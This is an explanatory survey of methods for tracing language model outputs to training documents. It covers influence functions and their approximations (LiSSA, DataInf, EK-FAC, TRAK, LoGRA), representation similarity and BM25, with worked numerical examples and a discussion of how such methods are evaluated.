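# Tracing language model outputs to training data: influence functions, representation similarity and text retrieval

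## What it means to trace an output to training data

Training data attribution scores a language model's training documents by the part each one played in a given output. Developers want these scores to help them find the source of a false claim or remove harmful examples from a dataset before the next training run. Researchers have developed many methods but agree little about which ones work. Some of the disagreement is technical, but much of it arises because researchers mean different things by "played a part".

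*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "Jean-Baptiste Forest was born in the city of:" with the completion "Paris". The prompt and completion together form the query, whose origin the researcher wants to find. The training data might include three documents. The first is a short biography that gives Forest's birthplace as Paris. The second is a long list of French painters and politicians, most of them born in Paris, that doesn't include Forest. The third is a quiz page full of lines in the form "So-and-so was born in the city of:", with the answers left blank.

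Only the biography contains the fact, but it is much less obvious which document pushed the model towards "Paris". It may have been the biography, though a model trained on text about thousands of Parisians with French names could produce "Paris" for almost any Jean-Baptiste. It would then give the same answer if the biography were removed from its training data. The quiz page may also have contributed, by making a name more likely than a date after the colon.

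For this query, Chang and colleagues' own method ranked 365 million documents and put first one about a different Jean-Baptiste, Jean-Baptiste Le Divelec, who turned the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* into animated GIFs. The document mentions neither Forest nor Paris. This could be a failure of the method, or a sign that the model was guessing from a first name.

Tracing an output to training data can mean two things. Factual attribution is the search for supporting documents, meaning documents that state or entail the fact in the output. Someone could do this by reading the corpus, without running the model. Causal influence is how much the output would change if a document were absent from training or given more or less weight. Nobody can determine this from reading alone, because it depends on the particular model and on everything else in its training data.

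The literature does not consistently distinguish the examples that cause an output from those that express the same fact. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced a widely used gradient-based method, defines fact tracing as identifying the examples that cause a model to generate a fact, but its benchmark gives credit for retrieving abstracts that express the fact. These are the same only if models learn facts from the documents that state them, which is disputed.

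### Some machine learning terms

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the text that followed. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. If the correct token is "Paris" and the model assigned it a probability of 20%, the loss is about 1.61. At 40%, the loss is about 0.92.

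The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is how fast the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. A training step computes the gradient on a small batch of documents and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient-based attribution relies on the fact that if a document's gradient points the same way as the query's gradient, a small enough training step on the document also lowers the loss on the query.

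Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token, at every layer, on the way to its prediction. Texts about similar things tend to have similar hidden states, so hidden states are useful for search, but they have nothing directly to do with learning.

Training usually comes in phases. The first and longest is pretraining, on an enormous general corpus. Chang and colleagues pretrained a model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text, a modest scale by commercial standards. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later phase on a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset, such as questions with good answers. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original parameters and training only small added matrices. The gradients over those matrices have far fewer entries than gradients over the whole model, which makes LoRA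 a convenient test bed for attribution methods, but the results may not carry over to pretraining.

### The main families of method

Influence functions estimate how the loss on the query would change if a document had been weighted slightly more or less in training, without retraining the model. The estimate combines the query's gradient, the document's gradient and a correction for the curvature of the loss. The Hessian, the matrix that describes this curvature, is too large to compute exactly for a language model, so every practical version approximates it.

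Representation similarity, or RepSim, ranks documents by how closely the model's hidden states for them match its hidden states for the query, without using gradients. BM25, a search formula from the 1990s, ranks documents without using the model. It scores each document by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words extra weight and adjusting for document length.

Another family of methods involves training many models on different subsets of the data and comparing them. Chang and colleagues credit these methods with some of the best results in the field, but rule them out for pretraining because it is "expensive to perform even once".

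### Testing against labels

The easiest way to judge a method is to label the right documents in advance and see how high the method ranks them. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues built the first such benchmark for facts in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022). They looked for facts that a pretrained model did not predict, turned sentences stating those facts into training examples, and fine-tuned the model on them until it had memorised the facts. The reasoning is that the inserted sentences must have taught the model these facts, so a good method should find them.

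Two scores are standard. Recall@k is the share of queries with at least one supporting document among the top k. The mean reciprocal rank, MRR, takes the rank of the first supporting document for each query, inverts it, and averages:

MRR = (1/|Q|) · Σ 1/rank(q)

where Q is the set of queries. If the first supporting document comes in at ranks 1, 2 and 10 for three queries, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53. Some papers use "recall" for the share of all supporting documents that the top k contains, which gives very different numbers. With eighty documents stating a fact, a top-10 list can hold at most an eighth of them. Recall figures from different papers are often not comparable for this reason alone.

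Akyürek and colleagues acknowledged three problems with their labels. First, a model could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that states it directly, or infer it from one that puts his birth in Honolulu, but the labels mostly cover literal statements. Second, the model may already have been close to predicting a fact before fine-tuning, in which case it learned very little from the labelled sentences (they call this saturation). Third, queries and supporting sentences tend to use the same names and phrases, which favors any method that counts words. To get around these problems, they added a synthetic dataset of invented entities, each with four spellings, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity".

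Later work confirmed that wording matters a lot. *FASTTRACK* (2024), another fact-tracing paper, found that BM25 retrieves passages that resemble the query whether or not they agree with it, and that its precision and recall drop sharply when the queries are paraphrased. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, swapped entities in the supporting evidence (Google for Microsoft, for example) to break the overlap in wording, and this changed how the methods ranked.

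Labels for a whole web corpus are harder to get. Chang and colleagues used a second model to judge whether a passage entails a fact, and a manual check found 13% false positives and 11% false negatives. For most of what people ask a chatbot, no labels exist. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts like "A cat's favorite activity is usually...", whose completions have no correct source document in the training data.

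Other tests label documents by class, or as harmful or harmless. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, gave each method some unsafe queries, and checked whether it ranked the hidden examples highest. The names of such scores vary, but accuracy is usually the share of queries whose top-ranked document has the right label, and coverage is the share of the labelled class that appears in a longer list of top-ranked documents.

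A high score here is weak evidence of causal tracing. When Jiao and colleagues added safe refusals written in the style of the unsafe examples, the attribution methods flagged many of the refusals too, so part of their earlier success had come from style. The performance of dedicated safety classifiers, which don't use the trained model at all, barely dropped. Since a tool can pass this test without using the model, passing it cannot show that a method has found the examples that influenced the model. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that the link between tasks like these and predicting the effect of removing training examples is often unclear.

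### Testing by retraining

The obvious way to measure a document's causal influence is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without the document and comparing the two models on the query. Bae and colleagues describe this as an idealised attribution method, and Anders and colleagues define influence as the change in the response when another model is trained without the document.

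Each document needs its own training run, which rules the experiment out for large models. The software library *dattri* (2024) comes with 5,000 leave-one-out models for each of two small experiments on handwritten digits. Training one such model for each document in Chang and colleagues' corpus would take 365 million pretraining runs.

A single comparison between a model trained with a document and one trained without it is unreliable, because training involves chance. The starting values of the parameters and the order of the documents are random. Two runs on identical data with different random seeds produce different models, and the difference between them can easily exceed the effect of one document among thousands. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) reports an experiment on 60,000 images of digits in which the true leave-one-out effects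 had an average p-value of 0.761 across 50 versions of the model. By convention, an effect is distinguishable from noise when its p-value is under 0.05.

Removing one training example can have an effect that is too small to detect in a few training runs. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), a small network trained on a dataset about concrete gave almost the same spread of outputs whichever example was removed, and the correlation between predicted and measured effects was close to zero. When the results were averaged over a very large number of random seeds, the predictions matched the measurements rather well. A near-zero correlation from a handful of runs may therefore be due to the small number of runs rather than a flaw in the method.

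Measuring the effect of individual training examples by retraining takes many runs, even with a small model. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) used GPT2-small, which has 124 million parameters. That is adequate for this experiment, but the leading commercial models are thought to be thousands of times larger. Starting with 1,024 training sequences, the study retrained the model without each of 50 sequences in turn, and repeated everything with 50 seeds. Including the runs on the full dataset, this took 50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 training runs to test about one twentieth of a very small dataset. Testing all 1,024 sequences in the same way would have taken more than 51,000.

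Leave-one-out also has a conceptual gap when many documents contain the same fact. Suppose forty biographies give Forest's birthplace. If any one is deleted, the model still answers "Paris" because of the other thirty-nine, so each biography gets a score near zero, although together they may be the whole reason for the answer. Removing documents in groups avoids this problem. Bae and colleagues delete the k documents that a method ranks highest for a test example, retrain, and check whether the model now gets the example wrong. Li and colleagues point out that when the number of passes over the data is fixed, removing documents also reduces the number of training steps, so some of the damage comes from shorter training. Comparing two methods that remove the same number of documents cancels most of this effect.

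### The linear datamodeling score

The usual compromise is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. The experimenter draws random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time, and trains a model on each subset. The attribution method predicts each model's output on a query by adding up its scores for the documents in that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the models' actual outputs, averaged over many queries. A score of 1 means the method put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means its ordering was no better than chance.

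Dropping half the data has a much larger effect than dropping one document, which makes it easier to detect. The test still takes a lot of compute. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets and retrained 5 to 100 times on each, for a total of 500 to 10,000 runs per setting.

The repeats are there because chance comes back in. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much. For a small image classifier, the variance between retrainings on the same subset was 3.43 times the variance that the choice of subset produced. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia text the ratio was 0.39. They give a formula for what this does to an ordinary (Pearson) correlation:

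observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

where λ is that ratio and R is the number of retrainings per subset. Put in the image classifier's 3.43, and a flawless attribution method would score only about 0.48 with one retraining per subset and 0.77 with five. With GPT-2's 0.39 it would score about 0.85 from a single run. So a mediocre LDS can reflect noisy retraining as much as a bad method, and comparing scores across papers with different values of R is risky. Vary and colleagues add two more sources of error, randomness inside the attribution method and the limited number of subsets, and show how to correct for all three. Their corrections reproduce the usual five-retraining score with two to five times fewer runs.

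The LDS doesn't show whether the top of the ranking is right. Forest's biography is in about half of the random subsets, but each of those also contains about half of the other documents, so its score is one small term in a very large sum. A method could predict the results for the subsets well overall and still misrank the few documents that a person would read. Summing the scores also treats the documents' effects as additive, and the effects of the forty biographies are not.

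### One extra training step

Retraining hundreds of times is infeasible for models with billions of parameters, so Chang and colleagues proposed the tail-patch score. They train the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved document and record the change in the probability of the target ("Paris", in the Forest query). The score is this change averaged over the top ten documents for each query, then over all queries.

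This intervenes on the actual model and takes little compute. But it measures what a document would add at the end of training, which is not quite what it added when the model first trained on it. The model might have learned Forest's birthplace from the biography early on, so that more training on it would add nothing. The score also places no limit on side effects, so a document that changes the model broadly can score well if "Paris" happens to rise as part of that change.

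Li and colleagues relied on tail-patch scores for models of 7 and 70 billion parameters, and one of their comparisons shows that the ranking of methods can depend on the metric. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they had another language model rate the relevance of each method's top document to the query from 1 to 5. RepSim averaged 2.83, ahead of LoGRA, a gradient-based influence method, at 2.49. On tail-patch, LoGRA scored higher, at 0.546% compared with 0.144% for RepSim.

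### Four readings of the evidence

Researchers draw four different conclusions from tests like these. The first is that influence functions fail on large language models, and that comparing hidden states works better and takes less compute. The second is that the failures come from crude approximations of the Hessian, particularly LiSSA and DataInf, and that influence functions work when estimated well. The third is that neither method is needed for facts, because plain text search finds the supporting documents at least as reliably. The fourth is that a fact's source and a prediction's cause are different things, so BM25 could correctly return Forest's biography while an influence function correctly returns something else.

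## How influence is estimated: LiSSA, DataInf and their successors

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s for problems small enough to solve exactly, such as one with 24 data points and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to neural networks. Using them on language models requires approximations, and different approximations can rank the same two documents in opposite orders.

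### Deriving the formula

Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over n documents:

R(θ) = (1/n) · Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

The minimiser of R(θ) is θ̂. Giving one document, z, a small extra weight ε changes the objective to R(θ) + ε·L(z, θ), whose minimiser θ̂(ε) depends on ε. Setting ε to −1/n removes the document, because it cancels that document's share of the average, while 1/n adds a second copy.

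The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every ε

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε·∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

Differentiate this with respect to ε and then set ε to zero. The first term gives the Hessian H of the average loss, multiplied by the rate at which the minimiser moves. The second gives the document's gradient, plus a piece that still has a factor of ε and so disappears. That leaves

H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and therefore dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

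This is how the parameters respond to the document. The chain rule turns it into the response of the query's loss:

dL(q)/dε = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A negative value means that extra weight on the document makes the query's completion more likely. It is easier to drop the minus sign, so that helpful documents get positive scores:

score = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Dividing the score by n gives the predicted rise in the query's loss after removing the document.

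The formula predicts the effect of removing a whole document by extrapolating linearly from an infinitesimal change in its weight. For example, a model with one parameter that learns the mean of 2, 4 and 9 by minimising half the squared error will learn 5. The formula predicts that removing the 9 will lower the mean by 4/3, but the mean actually falls by 2, to 3. The error is large because there are only three data points. With a million, each would have so little weight that the error would nearly vanish, at least in a model this simple.

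The inverse Hessian corrects for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points. Where the average loss curves steeply, a small move raises the loss on other documents a lot, so a document's gradient hardly shifts the minimiser. A gradient of the same size shifts it much further in a direction where the loss is almost flat, which gives the document more influence.

Leaving out the inverse Hessian gives the gradient dot product, which can get even the sign of the influence wrong. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and scored the training images for a test image of a 7. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 looked helpful and every training 1 looked harmful, because pixel values are never negative. Many of the training 7s were harmful once the inverse Hessian was included.

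### An example with two documents

Suppose a model has two parameters and two training documents. Document A has the gradient (4.47, 0) and document B has the gradient (0, 0.447). The query has the gradient (1, 1), so it depends equally on both parameters.

The methods below mostly estimate the curvature from gradients. When the loss is a negative log-probability, the average of the gradients' outer products can approximate the Hessian. Each outer product is a square table of all the pairwise products of a gradient's entries. A's table has 20 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and B's has 0.2 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere. Their average is diag(10, 0.1), the matrix with 10 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. By this estimate, the loss curves a hundred times more sharply along the first parameter than along the second.

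The gradient dot product ignores this and gives A 4.47 and B 0.45. The exact calculation divides each parameter's contribution by its curvature. With damping of 0.1 (explained below), the divisors are 10.1 and 0.2:

- A scores 4.47 / 10.1 = 0.44
- B scores 0.447 / 0.2 = 2.24

B now leads by about five to one. "Exact" here means only that the formula contains the true damped inverse, so retraining could still give a different result. The example shows how a reversal can happen, but the numbers were chosen to make it easy to see, so they don't indicate how often it occurs among real documents.

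### Assumptions and damping

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that H is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. The example violates the first assumption because the gradients of its two documents don't add up to zero, as they would at a minimum. Language models violate both assumptions. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, to save compute and avoid overfitting. The loss surface of a neural network also has many nearly flat directions and some that curve downwards.

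Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, justify using the formula by saying that the standard language-model loss is strongly convex, or bowl-shaped. This is a mistake because the loss is convex in the scores the model gives to possible next tokens, while the derivation needs it to be convex in the model's parameters.

The usual repair is damping, which replaces H with H + λI and so adds the same small number λ to the curvature in every direction. If the example had a third parameter that neither document affected, its curvature would be zero, and the undamped formula would divide by zero. Large models normally have this problem. *DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that an average of n outer products has a rank of at most n, so a model with more parameters than training documents always has directions with zero measured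 curvature.

The amount of damping can change the ranking. Without damping, B scores 4.47 and A scores 0.45, the reverse of their dot-product scores. They tie at 0.41 when damping is 1, and A ranks higher when damping is greater than 1. When damping is very heavy, the Hessian has little effect, and the ranking becomes that of the gradient dot product. Kwon and colleagues use a common rule that sets the damping, λ, to a tenth of the average curvature. In the example, λ is then 0.505, and B still ranks higher, but only by 0.74 to 0.43.

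Negative curvature makes the choice harder, because λ must then be larger than the size of the most negative curvature. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) reports a curvature of about −5 in one direction for an image model, but the model's regularisation, which acts like damping, was only of the order of 0.0001. Damping above 5 would make the matrix invertible but hide most differences between directions with curvature well below 5.

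Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which is the curvature the loss would have if the model's outputs changed linearly with its parameters. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so adding any positive λ to its diagonal makes it invertible.

This also changes what the score estimates, which is now the effect of reweighting a document while penalising any move away from the model's current parameters and outputs. That effect is well defined for a model that has not finished training, but it is more local than the effect of retraining from scratch. Grosse and colleagues leave open how well it captures the effects of training that people care about.

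Convexity may matter less than it seems. Schioppa and colleagues proved that if the Hessian is invertible at a point where the gradient is zero, the reweighted loss also has a zero-gradient point nearby, and the influence formula gives the direction towards it. But retraining may never reach that point, because small differences between two training runs can grow with every step. Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict the effect of a limited amount of fine-tuning but not of full retraining.

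Koh and Liang's best-known result on a non-convex model is consistent with this. They used an unconverged image network with 2,616 parameters, set the damping to 0.01, and got a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and measured changes in loss. However, they started each retraining run from the already trained parameters.

### LiSSA

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, but computing the score only requires the inverse Hessian multiplied by the query's gradient, which is a vector with one entry per parameter. The dot product of that vector with each document's gradient gives the document's score. Koh and Liang computed the vector first and then the dot products, and most later methods do the same.

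LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm) computes the vector step by step. Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, invented it as a faster way to train convex models. It relies on the geometric series, which for a number a between 0 and 1 gives

1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + (1 − a)³ + ...

If a is 0.5, the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., which approaches 2. The same series works for a matrix whose curvatures all lie between 0 and 1, so LiSSA first multiplies the damped Hessian by a small scale factor α. Starting from the query's gradient v, it repeats

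r₀ = v, rⱼ = v + (I − α(H + λI)) rⱼ₋₁

and finally multiplies the result by α. Each repetition adds a term to the series.

No step requires writing out the Hessian. Multiplying it by a vector takes about as much compute as calculating a gradient. With outer products of gradients, the calculation is even simpler, because each document's gradient is just multiplied by its dot product with the vector. Each step can use a random sample of documents, which adds noise. For a digit classifier, Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps each, though a single run was enough to identify the most influential images.

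The series converges at a different speed in each direction. In a direction with scaled curvature a, the share of the answer still missing after k terms is (1 − a)ᵏ. With α set to 1/10.1, the example has a scaled curvature of 1 along the first parameter, so the first term is exact there. Along the second parameter it is about 0.02, so each term removes only about 2% of the remaining error.

| Terms of the series | Score of A | Score of B |
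|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.443 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 0.443 | 0.405 |
| 12 | 0.443 | 0.477 |
| 50 | 0.443 | 1.413 |
| 100 | 0.443 | 1.933 |
| Exact inverse | 0.443 | 2.236 |

After one term, each score is the gradient dot product times a constant. A still leads after 10 terms. B takes the lead at 12, but its score takes 231 terms to come within 1% of its final value. Stopping early therefore biases the ranking towards documents with large gradients in steep directions.

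Agarwal and colleagues express this through the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. They show that, once the matrix has been scaled, cutting off the series after k terms leaves an error of at most κ·exp(−k/κ). In the example κ is 50.5, and their rule for choosing k, 2κ·ln(4κ), gives about 536 terms. In a language model, many curvatures are close to zero, so the smallest damped curvature is roughly λ. Reducing λ keeps more of the Hessian's information but raises κ, which makes LiSSA slower.

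LiSSA was designed for training models, where such a rough estimate was acceptable. Agarwal and colleagues note that the recursion amounts to gradient descent on a quadratic approximation of the loss, and gradient descent moves slowly in directions where the loss is nearly flat. The resulting error does little harm during training, because the next step starts from a fresh gradient and corrects the last one, but attribution has no next step to correct it.

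The series converges more slowly in every direction if the scale factor α is too small, and diverges if it is too large. With α set to 1 in the example, the first entry of the vector after ten terms is about −386 million, when the correct value is 0.099. Koh and Liang suggest tuning the scale until the series converges, which is difficult for a large model because each attempt takes a lot of compute. Kwon and colleagues, who used ten iterations, found that LiSSA often failed to converge on large models and that its scores reduced to the gradient dot product after they rescaled the gradients.

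### DataInf

DataInf has no series to cut short. Like the example, it builds the curvature of each layer from an average of outer products, one per document. Inverting that average is expensive. Inverting the damped outer product of a single gradient g is easy, because the matrix has the same curvature λ in every direction except along g. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse in closed form:

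(g gᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) · (I − g gᵀ / (λ + g·g))

DataInf inverts each document's matrix in this way and then averages the inverses. In other words, it swaps the order of averaging and inverting.

Swapping the order of averaging and inversion changes the result. For example, the average of 1 and 9 is 5, whose inverse is 0.2, but the average of their inverses, 1 and 0.11, is 0.56. For positive numbers, the average of the inverses is never smaller than the inverse of the average, and the gap grows as the numbers move apart. The same holds for damped curvature matrices.

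In the example, A's damped matrix is diag(20.1, 0.1), and its inverse is diag(0.05, 10). B's damped matrix is diag(0.1, 0.3), and its inverse is diag(10, 3.33). DataInf averages the two inverses to get diag(5.02, 6.67), whereas the exact inverse is diag(0.099, 5). With DataInf's average, A scores about 22.5 and B about 3.0, so DataInf ranks A first, as the gradient dot product does.

The error comes from the first parameter, a direction that only A's gradient makes steep. B's matrix is flat there, so its inverse contributes 10, the largest value the damping allows, and this dominates the average. Adding more documents like B would make the error worse. A direction is steep in DataInf's estimate only if nearly every document has a large gradient along it.

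Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the swap can cause significant errors, and they prove a limit on them. If the entries of the gradients and the damping are bounded, the spectral norm of the difference between the two matrices is at most O(d²), where d is the number of parameters in the layer. (The spectral norm is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector of length 1.)

The DataInf paper recommends the method for LoRA because of this bound. A weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million parameters. Rank-4 LoRA instead trains two thin matrices with a total of 32,768 parameters, so d is 512 times smaller and d² is about 262,000 times smaller. In one of the paper's tests, which used rank-1 LoRA, DataInf's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the exact scores, compared with 0.50 for the gradient dot product.

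The bound limits how fast the worst-case error can grow with the size of the layer, but it does not guarantee a small error for a small layer. The example has only two parameters, and the ranking is still wrong.

DataInf is fast. Its computing time grows in proportion to the number of documents times the number of parameters, and it needs memory for about one layer's gradient at a time. Kwon and colleagues list much higher requirements for LiSSA, which grow with the square of the layer size, but note that a version of LiSSA that works directly with gradients scales just as well. DataInf's remaining advantage is that it doesn't iterate. On one dataset, computing 4,500 scores took 13 seconds with DataInf, 70 seconds with the faster version of LiSSA and 11,279 seconds with the exact inverse.

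DataInf takes another shortcut in computing the curvature. It replaces the Hessian with outer products of gradients calculated from the training data's labels, but the identity behind this replacement holds on average when the labels are drawn from the model's own predictions. Grosse and colleagues draw the labels from the model because the version with training labels has "less favorable" properties.

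### EK-FAC

EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) inverts the matrix after averaging, but simplifies it first. It treats each layer separately, ignoring curvature that links parameters in different layers, and then simplifies further by using a regularity in how gradients are computed.

In a layer with M inputs and P outputs, the gradient for each weight on one token is the weight's input times the gradient at its output. All M × P weight gradients can therefore be computed from the M inputs and P output gradients.

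The older method, K-FAC, assumes that the inputs and the output gradients are statistically independent. This lets it replace the layer's curvature matrix with two smaller ones, an M × M matrix for the inputs and a P × P matrix for the output gradients. Their Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, approximates the full matrix. To invert this product, K-FAC only has to invert the two small matrices. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the full matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two small ones have 34 million in total.

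The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose the two parameters in the example are the weights of a layer with two inputs and one output. Document A has inputs (2, 0) and an output gradient of 2.236, and document B has inputs (0, 1) and an output gradient of 0.447. Multiplying each document's inputs by its output gradient gives the same gradients as before. K-FAC averages the squared inputs to get 2 and 0.5, averages the squared output gradients to get 2.6, and multiplies the averages to get curvatures of 5.2 and 1.3. The true curvatures are 10 and 0.1. With damping of 0.1, A scores 0.84 and B scores 0.32, so the order is wrong again.

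EK-FAC fixes this by measuring the curvatures again. It keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors, the perpendicular directions that the two small matrices define, and measures the average squared size of the actual gradients along each one. In the example, those directions are the two parameters themselves, which are the correct directions, so EK-FAC measures curvatures of 10 and 0.1 and reproduces the exact scores. In a real layer the directions are approximate, and measuring the curvature along them again does not fix their errors.

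EK-FAC applies damping simply by adding λ to each measured curvature before dividing by it. The correction also helps with text, where a document's gradient is a sum over tokens that are far from independent, so Grosse and colleagues found the directions as if the tokens were independent and then measured the curvatures with the full sums.

For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, EK-FAC stores two matrices of eigenvectors and one curvature per weight, or M² + P² + MP numbers in total. That is 3 times the number of weights in a square layer and 5.25 times the number in a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs. Finding the eigenvectors takes the most computation but happens only once per model. After that, each query takes a few matrix multiplications, whereas LiSSA may need thousands of steps. Grosse and colleagues found that the two methods were about equally accurate, and used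 EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters. To save effort, they covered only the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed.

Once the inverse takes little compute, most of the remaining compute goes to the documents' gradients. Computing these for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining did, and the simplest approach repeats the work for every query. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this work.

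The first was to run a text search with a variant of BM25 and score only the 10,000 top-ranked sequences. This greatly reduces computation, but it misses any influential document that shares few words with the query. It would also be unfair to compare BM25 with the resulting influence scores, because every candidate already ranks highly under BM25.

The second was to process many queries together. They multiplied each query's vector by the inverse Hessian, compressed the result into matrices of rank 32, and found that the compression barely changed the scores. Hundreds of compressed queries then fit in memory at once. They computed each document's gradient once, compared it with all of these queries, and discarded it.

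### Working in fewer dimensions

The alternative is to compress and store the documents' gradients so that later queries don't need another pass through the corpus. Compressing them requires choosing which gradient directions to discard.

Arnoldi-based influence functions keep only the directions in which the loss curves most steeply. Schioppa and colleagues recommend them when inverting the Hessian is unstable, because the method holds the parameters fixed in all the flatter directions and so never divides by a curvature near zero. But small gradients can have large effects in flat directions. Keeping only the steepest direction in the example would give A a score of 0.44 and B a score of exactly zero.

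TRAK multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, shortening each one from millions or billions of entries to a few thousand. Random projections approximately preserve dot products, so the short gradients can replace the long ones. The curvature matrix shrinks too. With 4,096 dimensions, it has about 17 million entries and is small enough to invert directly, without a series or an assumption about layers.

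TRAK also replaces the gradient of the loss in the formula derived above with the gradient of the log-odds of the correct answer, and weights each training example by 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. It averages its results over several separately trained models to reduce the noise from any one training run. Training several models is practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model.

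The projection can take a lot of memory and computation. For a weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and outputs, an ordinary random matrix that shortens the gradient to 4,096 numbers would have about 69 billion entries. LoGRA avoids this by using the same structure as K-FAC. It projects the inputs down to, say, 64 numbers and the output gradients down to 64, then multiplies the two short lists to get 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. The two projection matrices have about 524,000 entries in total, and LoGRA never has to build the full gradient.

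Projecting the gradients down to fewer numbers makes storage manageable. At two bytes per number, a full gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes, so the gradients of the 365 million documents in Chang and colleagues' corpus would take 5.8 exabytes. With 4,096 numbers per document, the total is about 3 terabytes. LoGRA stores a separate list for each weight matrix it covers, which multiplies its total by the number of matrices. This still requires computing every document's gradient once, but each new query then needs only its own gradient and a search through the stored ones. TrackStar, Chang and colleagues' method, also uses projected gradients.

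Compression can still lose the correction for curvature that the inverse Hessian was supposed to supply. If the example is projected onto a single dimension halfway between the two parameters, A's gradient becomes 3.16, B's 0.316 and the query's 1.41. The formula then divides both scores by the single remaining curvature, 5.05, so A's score is ten times B's. Real projections keep thousands of dimensions and lose much less, but when a projection mixes a steep direction with a flat one, inverting the smaller matrix cannot separate them again.

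## The case that influence functions fail and hidden states do better

A rough estimate of the inverse Hessian can rank two documents in the wrong order, but a two-parameter example can't show how often this happens in a real language model. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024, published in *Findings of EMNLP* 2025), Li and colleagues tested influence functions on real models and found that they mostly don't work. LiSSA, DataInf and the gradient dot product all performed worse, and on most tasks much worse, than RepSim, which compares hidden states and uses no gradients.

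### How RepSim scores a document

RepSim runs the model on a document once and keeps only the hidden state of the last token in the last layer. It does the same for the query and then measures how similar the two hidden states are. If h(z) is the document's hidden state and h(q) is the query's, the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

RepSim(q, z) = h(q)·h(z) / (‖h(q)‖ ‖h(z)‖)

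where ‖h‖ is the length of h. Two hidden states that point the same way score 1 and two at right angles score 0, however long they are. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, use the plain dot product h(q)·h(z) instead.

Li and colleagues chose the last token because its hidden state summarizes the meaning of the text. In models of this kind, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's hidden state depends on the whole document.

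RepSim takes little compute because it needs only a forward pass, the computation a model does anyway to predict the next token. A gradient also needs a backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much compute as the forward pass. RepSim doesn't require approximating a Hessian or choosing a damping value and number of iterations. It also needs less storage, since a hidden state in Llama2-7b has 4,096 entries, while the gradient over the LoRA matrices that Li and colleagues trained has about 2.1 million.

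No derivation connects the RepSim score to the effect of removing a document. Schoenegger and Roth say the method assumes that an example is influential if it lies close to the query in some feature space. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) add in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* that such methods typically use embeddings not optimised for attribution, which limits how faithful the methods can be.

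The two approaches do share some mathematics, though. The last layer of a classifier multiplies the hidden state h by a weight matrix W to get a score for each possible answer, then turns the scores into probabilities p. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is the table of products r hᵀ. Here r is the model's error, which is p minus a list with 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all the others. For two examples, the dot product of these gradients splits into two factors:

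(r hᵀ)·(r′ h′ᵀ) = (r·r′) × (h·h′)

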